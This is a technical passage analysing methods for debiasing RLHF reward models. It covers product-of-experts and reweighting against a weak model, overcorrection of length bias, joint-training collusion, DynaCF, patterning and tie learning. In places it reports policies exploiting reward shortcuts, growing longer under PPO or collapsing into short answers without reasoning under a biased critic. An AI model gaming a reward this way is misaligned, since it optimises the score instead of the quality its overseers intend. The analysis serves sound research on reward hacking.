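This is lowest when the odds $\sigma(u)/\sigma(-u)$ equal $p(1-q)/\big((1-p)q\big)$. Taking logarithms gives the same answer in both cases:

$$u^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - v.$$

With unlimited data and a main model flexible enough to fit any margin, both losses therefore train its margin to equal the log-odds of the human preference minus the weak margin. If 80% of people prefer A and the weak model gives A 70%, the main margin is $1.39-0.85=0.54$, and the main model gives A a probability of about 0.63. If the weak model also gives A 80%, the main margin is zero and the main model gives A a probability of 0.5, even though most people prefer A. With limited data or a less flexible model, the two losses can give different results because they weight the pairs differently.

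*Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) derives this optimum for classifiers, where the main model's probabilities are proportional to the true probabilities divided by the weak model's. It also proves that the main model picks the wrong label exactly when the weak model gives the best label more than its true probability. If 80% of people prefer A but the weak model gives A 90%, the main model gives A 31%.

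Reweighting by one minus the weak probability has the same optimum as product of experts only because there are two labels. With three, the optima differ, and reweighting can fail where the product succeeds. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) added a code to MNLI hypotheses that usually ruled out one of the three labels. The weak model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly uniform and reweighting did little. This failure cannot occur with a preference pair, because ruling out one response leaves only the other.

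A small change to the weight can reverse the main model's preference. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) squares the weight in one of its classifier losses. On preference pairs, squaring would subtract the weak model's margin twice. In the earlier example, the weak model is less confident in A (70%) than people are (80%), yet the main model would then give A only 42%.

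The optimum also has a simple form in terms of scores. Suppose human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with some score $h(x,y)$, which includes any bias the annotators have, and suppose the weak model is a reward model with score $w(x,y)$. The main model then learns

$$r(x,y) = h(x,y) - w(x,y) + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt and has no effect on any comparison. Down-weighting easy pairs thus amounts to subtracting one score from another, and whatever the weak model has learned is subtracted, whether or not it is a shortcut.

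### Subtracting quality along with length

A small example shows the effect on length. Let $a$ be the difference in quality between two responses and $\ell$ their difference in length, both scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The correlation between $a$ and $\ell$ is 0.4, because better answers tend to be somewhat longer. Annotators care only about quality. To keep the algebra exact, suppose they report how much better one response is. The target is then $a$ itself, and both models use least squares.

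A weak model that sees only length learns the slope of $a$ on $\ell$, which is the covariance divided by the variance of $\ell$, or 0.4. Its margin is $0.4\ell$, and the main model learns the rest:

$$u = a - 0.4\,\ell.$$

The covariance of this margin with length is $0.4-0.4=0$, so the score looks free of length bias on the training data. But debiasing has created a bias against length that the annotators didn't have. At any given quality, the score drops by 0.4 points for each additional standard deviation of length, so a response that is half a standard deviation worse and two standard deviations shorter wins by 0.3.

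Now suppose the annotators also like length for its own sake, so that the target is $a+b\ell$. The weak model's slope becomes $0.4+b$, and the main model learns

$$a+b\ell-(0.4+b)\ell = a-0.4\,\ell.$$

The result is the same for every $b$ because subtraction removes the annotators' bias exactly, but it also removes the legitimate association. Ordinary training leaves a length coefficient of $b$, so the debiased model is closer to pure quality only if $|b|$ is greater than 0.4. If $b$ is 0.1, debiasing replaces a small preference for long answers with a preference for short ones that is four times as strong.

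The logistic loss that reward models use makes this slightly milder. If $\sigma(a)$ is the probability that people prefer the first response, the weak model's slope is about 0.35 instead of 0.4, because averaging over the unseen quality differences pulls its predictions toward one half. A true length bias of 0.4 then changes the remaining coefficient from −0.35 to −0.29.

The share of pairs in which the longer response wins isn't enough to tell which situation a dataset is in. If the two differences are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.4, the better response is longer in $\tfrac12+\arcsin(0.4)/\pi$ of all pairs, or 63.1%, so annotators who ignore length could produce that share. It happens to be the same share that Singhal and colleagues found in RLCD.

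The argument for multiplying the two models' predictions requires the shortcut and the remaining features to be independent once the label is known, as in the argument from Bayes' rule for joint training. This is fairly plausible in NLI, where workers were given the label before they wrote anything, and a worker who had to write a contradiction used a negation. In preference data, the responses are written before they are labeled. Good answers were already longer before anyone compared them, and length and quality stay related even when we know which response won. This example therefore does not meet the requirement.

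Other debiasing methods make the same subtraction in different ways. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) takes a finished reward model, estimates the average score of responses at each length, and subtracts it. The paper explicitly states the assumption that, for any two lengths, the true margin between responses of those lengths must average zero. In the example, that margin averages $0.4\ell$. *ODIN* (2024) trains one output of a reward model to correlate with length and a second output not to, then keeps only the second. If the first output is a multiple of $\ell$ and the two must add up to $a$, the only remainder uncorrelated with length is again $a-0.4\ell$.

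A correlation of zero is therefore weak evidence that a reward model treats length correctly. Huang and colleagues calibrated 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, which reduced the average absolute rank correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy also rose, by 3.11 points on average for the best variant. These gains suggest that many of the models had a length bias larger than the legitimate association in the test pairs, and subtraction helps in that case.

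Accuracy on subsets is also ambiguous. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then penalize the reward model for correlating with that prediction. Accuracy fell on pairs where the chosen response was longer, which made up 58% of the data, and rose on the others. They interpret the drop as a sign that the model has stopped using the shortcut, since a model that ranks only by length would get all of those pairs right. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that a fixed length penalty and the method of Huang and colleagues often have the same effect.

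In the example, however, overcorrection also causes such a fall. With normally distributed differences, the score $a-0.4\ell$ picks the better response in 87% of all pairs. It is always right when the better response is shorter, but only 79% of the time when it is longer. A reward model that had learned $a$ would be right in both cases. The gains that Zhao and colleagues report indicate that there was some length bias to remove, but the losses do not show whether Zhao and colleagues removed too much.

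There is some direct evidence of overcorrection. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found it in several reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias. Its method for undoing the overcorrection changed the scores of shorter responses by less than 10%, and those of long responses by up to 20% in one of the models. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) varied the strength of a debiasing penalty and found that when it was too strong, the measured bias was low but accuracy on RewardBench dropped significantly.

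These methods explicitly target length. An experiment by Clark and colleagues shows that a main model trained against a separate weak model also learns to subtract the weak model's contribution. They put a code for one of the labels in front of each MNLI hypothesis and one of two markers at the end. The code was right 90% of the time with one marker and random with the other. The weak model saw only the code, so it relied on the code in both cases. Where the marker showed that the code was random, the main model learned to cancel the weak model's contribution, and it kept doing so after the weak model was removed. It then gave the label in the code an average probability of 22.5%, compared with the 33% expected if it had ignored the code.

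### When a policy maximizes the score

A classifier outputs the label with the highest score, so subtracting too much does no harm unless it changes which label that is. When human preference is 0.8 and the weak prediction is 0.7, the margin shrinks by more than half, but the main model still picks the same response. But a policy responds to the size of every difference in score.

How the policy responds to $a-0.4\ell$ depends on the responses available to it. Suppose that the reference model's responses to a prompt have normally distributed quality and length, each with a variance of one, and that their correlation is $\rho$. Multiplying this distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the formula for the optimal policy, shifts its averages and leaves its spread unchanged. With $r$ equal to quality minus 0.4 times length, the shifts are

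$$\Delta_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1-0.4\rho}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{length}} = \frac{\rho-0.4}{\beta}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.4, as in the training pairs, the average length stays the same. Optimizing quality alone would have made responses longer by $0.4/\beta$, because better answers tend to be longer, but the debiased reward cancels this growth. As a result, the policy gains about 8% less quality for the same KL divergence from the reference model.

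If the policy can vary length without affecting quality, $\rho$ is zero and responses become shorter by $0.4/\beta$, or 0.8 standard deviations when $\beta=0.5$. This case is realistic because preference pairs may combine responses from strong and weak models, whose length and quality vary together. The policy instead chooses among its own responses to one prompt, where length and quality may be much less correlated. The score was uncorrelated with length only on the training pairs, and a later section covers a theorem on how far audits on such pairs can be trusted.

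Policies seem to follow whatever dependence on length remains in the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) rewarded a policy with scores from a learned critic that favored short answers. Within 100 steps, responses became 73% shorter and the policy stopped reasoning. The gap between the reward and the true accuracy grew from 0.19 to 0.70, while validation accuracy fell by 17 points.

In another experiment from the same paper, four versions of the reward differed only in how much of the length effect they removed. In order from no removal to full removal, they changed response length by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. The fully debiased version had the highest held-out accuracy for most of its run, so the extra length was not necessarily unhelpful. This debiasing also avoided part of the problem in the linear example, because it measured the effect of length separately among correct and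 incorrect answers. In that example, measuring the slope at a fixed quality gives $b$ instead of $0.4+b$, and subtracting it leaves exactly $a$. But this method requires knowing which answers are correct and already suspecting that length is a shortcut.

Subtraction also changes the scale of the reward, which can make debiasing look more effective than it is. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{m/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.5$, this factor is 16 for a margin of 1.39 and 2.9 for the debiased margin of 0.54, so with the same $\beta$ the debiased policy stays closer to the reference model. If the ordinary reward makes responses longer, the debiased one will probably lengthen them less, even if debiasing has removed nothing specific to length. *ODIN* observed this effect with an ordinary reward model, where raising $\beta$ limited the growth in length but brought the policy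 closer to its starting point and worsened its win score.

Small differences in score can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a policy's responses all get similar scores, optimization is slow no matter how accurate the reward model is. A fair comparison would match the policies' KL divergence from the reference model, or rescale the scores first. Dividing all scores by their standard deviation restores the scale but not the balance between quality and length. In the example, it turns $a-0.4\ell$ into $1.09a-0.44\ell$.

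### Joint training leaves the split open

So far, the weak model has been fixed before the main model's training starts. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) instead trains both parts of a product-of-experts reward model together, using only the combined loss. The optimum then determines only the sum $u+v$. For any function $f(x,y)$, replacing the main score $r$ with $r+f$ and the weak score $w$ with $w-f$ leaves every combined prediction and the loss unchanged.

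Some of these splits are impossible because the weak model cannot represent quality, so the main model has to. But the weak model can represent simple patterns such as length, which the method is supposed to assign to it. In the linear example with unbiased annotators, the main model can learn $a-c\ell$ and the weak model $c\ell$ for any $c$. At $c=0$ the main model has learned quality, at $c=0.4$ it overcorrects by penalizing length, and at $c=-1$ it strongly favors length while the weak model cancels this out. All three fit the training data equally well, but only the main model's score is used to train the policy.

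In practice, the split depends on how training proceeds. Shen and colleagues use a smaller weak model, add noise to its inputs and typically give it three times the main model's learning rate. If both models are linear, start from zero and use plain gradient descent, the weak model's length coefficient is always three times the main model's. After training, the main model has a quarter of the annotators' length bias, and none of the legitimate association has been subtracted. This would be better than the result a fixed weak model gives for moderate biases. But it requires both models to represent length in the same way, which isn't guaranteed for two different neural networks.

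*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) shows that networks trained on a combined loss do use such freedom. Members of its image-classification ensembles shifted their outputs in opposite directions, so that the shifts canceled in the average. Five small networks reached 62.7% accuracy on ImageNet when trained together and 68.1% when trained separately. Those ensembles kept all their members after training, but a debiased reward model is used without its partner, so any shift that the partner canceled stays in the reward.

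Giving the weak model its own loss determines the split but brings back the full subtraction. Suppose the training loss is the combined loss plus $\lambda$ times the weak model's own loss. Whatever the weak model predicts, a flexible main model can supply the rest, so the combined loss does not constrain the weak model at the optimum. The weak model then learns its own best prediction, and its slope in the example is again $0.4+b$. This holds for any positive $\lambda$, including the 0.2 that Clark and colleagues use in joint training, if we leave out their independence constraint. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues get the same result more directly by training the weak model only on its own loss, with only features chosen in advance as input.

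Another solution is to specify what each part should learn. *ODIN* argues that the parts can't be separated without supervision unless the models and data have suitable built-in tendencies, so it uses measured length to train its two outputs. *CoLD* (2025) does something similar for process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. It trains the main model's scores to correlate less with length and the bias model's scores to correlate more. Both methods require someone to have identified the shortcut first.

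Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that one can recover the factors behind the intended preferences even without a proxy for the spurious ones. Their proof relies on assumptions about how the data were generated rather than on knowledge of the shortcut. A small model trained only on the combined loss has no such guarantee.

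### Subtracting only part of the weak margin

Two techniques from NLI subtract less of the weak margin. With two labels, annealing multiplies the weak margin $v$ by its exponent $\alpha$, so the main model's target becomes the human log-odds minus $\alpha v$. Utama and colleagues end training at $\alpha = 0.8$, where the main model in the linear example would learn $a-0.32\ell$ if it fully adapted to that last stage. Adding the ordinary loss has a similar effect. In the least-squares version, giving that loss a weight of 0.3, as Sanh and colleagues do, divides the weak margin by 1.3 and leaves $a-0.31\ell$.

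The table shows what the main model learns with each method about a response that 80% of people prefer, given unlimited data. Each column is for a different probability that the weak model assigns to that response.

| Training method | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts, or reweighting | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| The same, annealed to $\alpha=0.8$ | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
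| Product of experts plus 0.3 × ordinary loss | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Confidence regularization, with an accurate teacher | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Confidence regularization is different because it only flattens the teacher's predictions, so it never reverses a preference. It also cannot remove one completely. If people choose the longer of two equally good responses 63% of the time, and the teacher and the weak model have both learned this, the main model still prefers the longer one 56% of the time.

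Results in question answering suggest that partial subtraction helps when the weak model has learned something useful. Sanh and colleagues tested BERT on passages to which other researchers had added misleading sentences. Product of experts raised its F1 score from 54.0 to 54.9, and adding the ordinary loss raised it to 56.8. On the original passages, the scores were 88.7 with ordinary training, 83.1 with product of experts and 86.5 with both losses. Sanh and colleagues suspect that the weak model had learned useful information that should not be removed entirely.

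Another repair from classification, by Xiong and colleagues, recalibrates the weak model so that its confidence matches its accuracy. This improved results on the challenge sets in their experiments. Recalibration prevents reversals caused by overconfidence, but the weak model in the linear example is not overconfident, because its slope of 0.4 gives the best possible prediction from length.

Clark and colleagues train the main model to set the weight of the weak model's prediction on each example, which fixed the cancellation in their experiment with the markers. But the main model can then learn the shortcut itself and reduce that weight to zero. They discourage this with a penalty whose strength they had to tune on the test set. Their later work on joint training retains some of what the weak model learned by using it to rule out very unlikely answers at test time. With only two responses,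 ruling one out means choosing the other, so this would bring the shortcut back.

For the linear example, the right amount to subtract is easy to calculate. Subtracting a fraction $\alpha$ of the weak margin leaves a length coefficient of $b-\alpha(0.4+b)$, which is zero when

$$\alpha = \frac{b}{0.4+b}.$$

The correct fraction is zero if annotators have no length bias, one half if their bias is 0.4, and close to one if their bias is very large. The weak model's predictions depend only on the sum $0.4+b$, so they do not determine this fraction. Separating 0.4 from $b$ requires comparisons between responses that differ in length but not in quality, and collecting those requires knowing that length is the shortcut.

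## Experiments with down-weighting in reward model training

Shen and colleagues ran the closest existing test of weak-model debiasing on a reward model. They trained a small reward model and a large one together as a product of experts, then trained a policy on the large one. The policy wrote shorter answers, but it is less clear that the small model had isolated the shortcut. Later methods also down-weight suspect preference pairs, but identify them without a weak model.

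### A small reward model trained alongside a large one

Shen and colleagues use a large model with 7 billion parameters, the main expert, and a small one, the bias expert, which is a 560-million-parameter version of the language model BLOOMZ. Both learn from human preference pairs, mainly from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH). Random noise is added to the vectors that represent the words in the bias expert's input. The noise blurs the meaning of a response but leaves its length unchanged, so length becomes one of the easiest things to learn. The learning rates they list (8 × 10⁻⁶ for the bias expert and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the main expert) differ by a factor of 1.6, although their text describes a factor of three as typical.

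After training, they discard the bias expert and train a policy on the main expert's scores using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary reward model for three base models. The correlations are rank correlations between score and length, and the lengths are averages over the policy's answers to HH prompts.

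| Base model | Correlation, ordinary reward model | Correlation, debiased | Length before PPO | Length after PPO, ordinary reward | Length after PPO, debiased reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 0.24 | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA | 0.26 | 0.24 | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 0.14 | 513 | 689 | 586 |

The correlation fell by 39% for BLOOMZ, 24% for Alpaca and only 8% for LLaMA. PPO made the answers longer every time, and debiasing removed 50% to 70% of that growth, both on HH and on a second dataset, rm-static. The lengths are probably in characters. They can't be in tokens, because Shen and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens but list a length of 921 for an example answer of about 150 words.

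The outputs could be shorter partly because the policy moved less from its starting point. Shen and colleagues normalized the reward scores before PPO, which rules out a difference in reward scale as the cause, but they did not compare how far the policies had moved in KL divergence.

Human judges preferred the debiased policy to the ordinary PPO policy 57.5% of the time, with ties counted as half. The figure was 59.6% with GPT-4 as the judge. The debiased policy won only 54.2% of human comparisons against the model from before PPO. This smaller lead suggests that ordinary PPO may have made the answers slightly worse, so part of the debiased policy's advantage over the ordinary PPO policy may come from avoiding that harm. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they used a limited number of samples and give no margin of error.

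They also scored the policies' answers with five reward models and concluded that their method earns higher rewards with shorter answers. Their table only partly supports this. The debiased policy scored higher than the ordinary one in 11 of 30 comparisons (three base models, two datasets and five reward models). The reward model based on GPT-J, an older open language model, gave it the lower score in all six of its comparisons. These scores are hard to interpret, because a reward model that favors length will give lower scores to a policy that writes less.

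They also trained a policy on the bias expert alone, with a more worrying result. On rm-static, four of the five reward models, including both debiased ones, gave this policy the highest score. The debiased LLaMA model scored it 3.85, compared with 3.43 for the policy trained on a debiased reward. GPT-J gave it the lowest score of any policy. So the debiased reward models still favored much of what the bias expert had learned, whether that was a shortcut or real quality.

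The formula in the paper for combining the two experts raises another question. With $r_\phi$ for the main expert's score and $r_\psi$ for the bias expert's, it reads

$$\hat r(x,y) = \text{Softmax}\big(\log r_\phi(x,y) + \log r_\psi(x,y)\big).$$

They can't have computed exactly this, because reward scores can be negative, as many in their results are, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. One plausible reading is that they meant the exponentials of the scores, with the softmax taken over the two responses, which makes the result the combined probability of each response. But their loss applies a sigmoid to the difference between the two values of $\hat r$. That difference cannot exceed 1, so the loss could never fall below 0.31, however well the models did. Adding the margins, as in the standard product of experts, would remove this limit. Either way, joint training doesn't determine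 how much each model contributes to the combined prediction.

The accuracies suggest that they hardly divided it. With BLOOMZ on HH, an ordinary reward model picked the chosen response in 66.9% of test pairs. The product of experts raised this to 67.1%, and adding noise raised it to 67.5%. (The paper labels these rows "without", apparently by mistake, since a model trained without the product of experts would have no bias expert.) The bias expert was right in 66.7% of pairs without noise and 66.6% with noise, so the noise barely affected what the bias expert could learn.

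In a separate comparison of model sizes from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the two experts scored within one percentage point of each other at every size. The smallest bias expert scored only 56.4%, and the 66.7% from the previous test matches the result at 7.1 billion parameters. That test may therefore have used a bias expert as large as the main one, rather than a weak model.

In natural language inference, TinyBERT was 17 points less accurate than BERT, and the method broke down when the weak model became too good at the task. The weak model therefore has to be clearly less accurate than the main one, and a bias expert that nearly matches the main expert is not. Such a bias expert has probably also learned more than length, since always picking the longer response would have been right in only 56 to 63% of pairs in the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, though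 HH was not one of them. Similar accuracy gives little reason to think that one expert learned the shortcut and the other learned quality, although it doesn't prove that they learned the same things.

Shen and colleagues write that their weak learner captures the length shortcut without prior information about length. The loss contains no length term, but they chose noise that preserves length, and length is the only shortcut they measured. Wang and colleagues accordingly list the method among those that specify the bias in advance. The noise may make other shortcuts harder to find, because flattery and stock phrases depend on the words it blurs. The experiment partly reduced a known shortcut and did not test whether the method removes unknown ones.

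### Reweighting pairs by edits or by benchmark losses

Two methods from 2026 change how much each preference pair counts, and both were tested on RM-Bench, the challenge set from the first section. It has 1,327 prompts about chat, code, math and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, both written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown such as headings and lists. Pairing every style of the correct response with every style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The incorrect response has the richer style in the Hard split, the correct one does in the Easy split, and the styles match in the Normal split. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three, so the gap between Easy and Hard indicates how much a model relies on style.

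Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, look for pairs whose margin depends on surface features. They use fixed rules to edit the chosen response, for example by removing formatting or padding, and try to keep its content the same. Let $m$ be the reward model's margin on the original pair and $m'$ its margin after an edit. A pair's sensitivity $s$ and its weight $w$ in the loss are

$$s = \overline{|m-m'|} + \mu\,\overline{\mathbf{1}[m'<0]}, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1-s),$$

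where the bars denote averages over the edits and $\mu$ sets an extra penalty for edits that make the model prefer the rejected response. If removing the bullet points lowers a margin from 1.5 to 0.9, the pair's weight falls to 0.4. If the margin stays at 1.5, the pair keeps its full weight, even though it is just as easy. A weak model's confidence can't make this distinction, so weak-model reweighting would reduce the influence of both pairs.

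Wang and colleagues call their method patterning. They first train an ordinary reward model, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, on 74,508 preference pairs. They then estimate how the loss on each RM-Bench split would change if a given pair counted slightly more. To do this, they sample many parameter settings close to the trained ones and check whether the pair's loss and the split's loss rise and fall together. If they do, giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on that split. These estimates form a matrix $\chi$ with a row for each split and a column for each pair. The weight of pair $j$ is

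$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\chi^{+}\,d\mu\big)_j,$$

where $d\mu$ lists the desired changes in loss, $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which finds the smallest change in weights that would produce them, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $d\mu=(2,-1,-2)$ for Easy, Normal and Hard, the method deliberately makes the model worse on Easy and better on Hard. They then train a new reward model with these weights. When a weight is negative, as it was for 5.3% of pairs, they swap the chosen and rejected responses, which goes well beyond down-weighting.

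| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 36.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning with 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 17.0 |
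| Gemma 2 9B, patterning with 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 29.4 |

The two methods improved Hard accuracy in different ways. With three targets, patterning closed more than half of the gap between Easy and Hard, but it lost as much accuracy on Easy as it gained on Hard, so the average of the two stayed at 65%. Accuracy on Normal fell slightly. The reward model therefore relied less on style without becoming better at recognizing correct answers. DynaCF left most of the gap, but its 4-billion-parameter model improved by 3.8 points on Normal, where style can't help, so at least some of its gain came from better judgment of content.

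Patterning reduced Easy accuracy most on RM-Bench requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to answer them. Easy accuracy on these requests fell from 96.3 to 52.2%, compared with drops of 25.0 points on chat and 11.4 on math. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop on harmless requests to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Patterning had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. When they set the weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard was intact.

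In these pairs, the longer response was better because it answered the question, so reducing the reward for length also reduced the reward for answering. Wang and colleagues could find the cause by inspecting the weight that patterning gives each pair. They also tried separate targets for each split of each prompt type, 15 in all. This nearly eliminated the problem with harmless requests but reduced the gain on Hard from 14.2 to 10.2 points. It also lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the three-target version.

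The RM-Bench results make patterning look somewhat better than it is, because its targets came from the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. DynaCF did not train on RM-Bench, but its edits remove much the same features that the benchmark varies. DynaCF also improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, from 63.5 to 66.1% for the smaller model and from 67.9 to 68.0% for the larger one. Liu and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a policy, and Wang and colleagues leave targets based on a policy's behavior to future work.

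### Fixed weights and weights that follow the model

DynaCF recalculates its weights throughout training. To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues also calculated them less often. Hard accuracy was 41.3% with ordinary training, 38.5% with weights fixed before training, and 40.2% with weights calculated once after a short warmup. When the weights were updated repeatedly, accuracy rose steadily with the frequency of updates, from 44.1% to 50.0%.

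Liu and colleagues explain this failure by the fact that, before training, a reward model has not yet learned the preferences from which its shortcuts emerge, so its sensitivity to an edit is a poor guide to the shortcuts it will later use. Although a frozen weak model's weights are also fixed, this explanation does not apply to it, because it has already trained on preference labels.

The weights calculated after the warmup are closer to Utama and colleagues' method, because they also come from a model that has seen only a little of the data. They did not help, but there is little evidence that they did harm. Hard accuracy was 1.1 points below ordinary training, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments the standard deviation between five ordinary runs was 1.2 points. That figure is for a different model and dataset, so it is only a rough guide.

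Patterning shows that fixed weights can work. Wang and colleagues calculate the weights once and keep them fixed while training the new reward model, and Hard accuracy still rises by 14.2 points. The important difference is probably that these weights come from a fully trained reward model, which has already learned the shortcut. A weak model would also have to train long enough to learn the shortcut, but stop before it learns the task.

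A frozen weak model also has to indicate what will be easy for a different, stronger model to learn. Patterning provides some evidence that this information transfers between models. When Wang and colleagues reused weights calculated with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points for the 2-billion version and 13.6 points for the 27-billion one. For Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different model family, the gain was only 2.8 points (standard error 1.6). This favors choosing a weak model from the same family as the main one. However, the 9-billion model was not weak. It had been trained on the full dataset, and calculating its weights took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors, so the result does not show that a small, briefly trained model would provide equally useful weights.

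### Methods that require less knowledge of the shortcut

DynaCF requires somebody to write rules for the features it should remove. If a reward model favors answers that flatter the user and no rule removes flattery, the margins on pairs with flattering answers won't change, and those pairs will keep their full weight. The method also edits only the chosen response, so it can miss shortcuts in the rejected one.

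Patterning needs a benchmark on which the shortcut gives wrong answers, though it does not need a description of the shortcut. RM-Bench already provided such a benchmark for length and formatting. Wang and colleagues suggest targeting flattery by contrasting more and less flattering datasets, but this too would require someone to suspect the shortcut first.

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) address several shortcuts at once, but measure each one separately, for example by counting words or having a language model rate tone. They do so even though they point out that annotations of such features are hard to obtain for preference data.

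The simplest way to counter a shortcut without identifying it is to give less weight to every pair that is easy for the reward model itself. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a ranking loss that gives less weight to easy pairs and more to difficult ones, intended to prevent overfitting to the many easy pairs in the data. Like a weak model's confidence, such a loss does not distinguish pairs that are easy because of a shortcut from pairs that are easy because one response is obviously better.

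Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, use a more specific sign of a shortcut, which is that the reward model can choose between two responses without seeing the prompt. This resembles the use of hypothesis-only classifiers in natural language inference. They found that a published reward model gave roughly the same margins after they replaced the prompts with others from the dataset, so it was largely ignoring the prompt when it judged responses.

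To measure this for a pair of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, they calculate the model's margin $\Delta r(x',y_1,y_2)$ for various other prompts $x'$, giving more weight to prompts that could plausibly have led to these responses. They then find the number $\Delta_2$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x',y_1,y_2)-\Delta_2\big)\big] = \tfrac12.$$

This is the part of the margin that does not depend on the prompt, because subtracting it leaves the model with no preference on average. During training, they update the reward model on pairs where this part is small or favors the rejected response. They return the other pairs to the pool a limited number of times. The calculation uses the current reward model, so the selection changes as the model learns, as in DynaCF.

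They first tested down-weighting on data in which they had made the longer response the chosen one in 80% of pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. They then used 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, without planting or naming any shortcut. Accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for a reward model based on Llama 3 8B and from 66% to 75% for one based on Mistral 7B. RRM, a method that adds specially constructed pairs to the training data, reached 77% with Llama and 70% with Mistral.

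The method also helped in a simple form of optimization. Mao and colleagues had a language model write 32 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to select the best. With their method, the selected answers' win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 45.1% to 48.3%. The length-adjusted win rate rose more, from 35.8% to 44.7%, which suggests that the ordinary reward model had been selecting answers partly for their length.

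These are the most encouraging results for a method that doesn't target a specific shortcut, but they don't show what the method removed from the ordinary data. Accuracy could also have risen because the model spent more of its training on difficult pairs. The method can only find shortcuts that are visible in the responses alone. A reward model that favors agreement with the user's opinion needs the prompt to identify that opinion, so the method would treat the preference as prompt-related and miss it. Some real qualities, such as clear writing and correct arithmetic, are also visible without the prompt, and the method postpones pairs that show them.

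### Ties as a source of missing information

In the linear example from the previous section, working out how much length to subtract required comparisons between responses that differ in length but not in quality. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, add such comparisons, which they call ties, to the training data. They label either response as the winner with equal probability, so the loss on a tie is lowest when the model gives both responses the same score.

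Unlike subtracting a weak model's predictions, adding ties doesn't create a preference for short answers. If ties make up a quarter of the pairs in the linear example, and their answers differ in length as much as those in other pairs, least squares reduces the length coefficient from $b$ to $0.72b$. If ties make up half, it becomes $0.46b$. As the share of ties grows, the coefficient approaches zero but never passes it, and when annotators have no length bias it stays at zero.

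Moya and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that collecting more ordinary pairs from the same source generally does not remove a shortcut. They identify two causes: chosen responses may have more of the feature on average, and the feature may be correlated with quality. These effects can cancel, and do so exactly in the linear example with unbiased annotators. The word "generically" in the theorem allows for this exception, but the exception is important because debiasing by subtraction does the most harm in this case.

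Moya and colleagues' main experiment with a language model used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy learned to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as the building's age and lobby size only correlated with the right choice. When they reversed that correlation in the test data, accuracy was 64.2% after ordinary training and 86.7% after training with ties. Accuracy on ordinary test data stayed at about 92%.

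In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) asked which ties are most useful. A tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same score, so they selected the ties whose two scores differed most. On a version of the hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, they inserted emojis so that the safer of two responses usually had more of them in training and fewer in testing. Selected ties gave 68.4% accuracy on this task, and random ones gave 59.3%.

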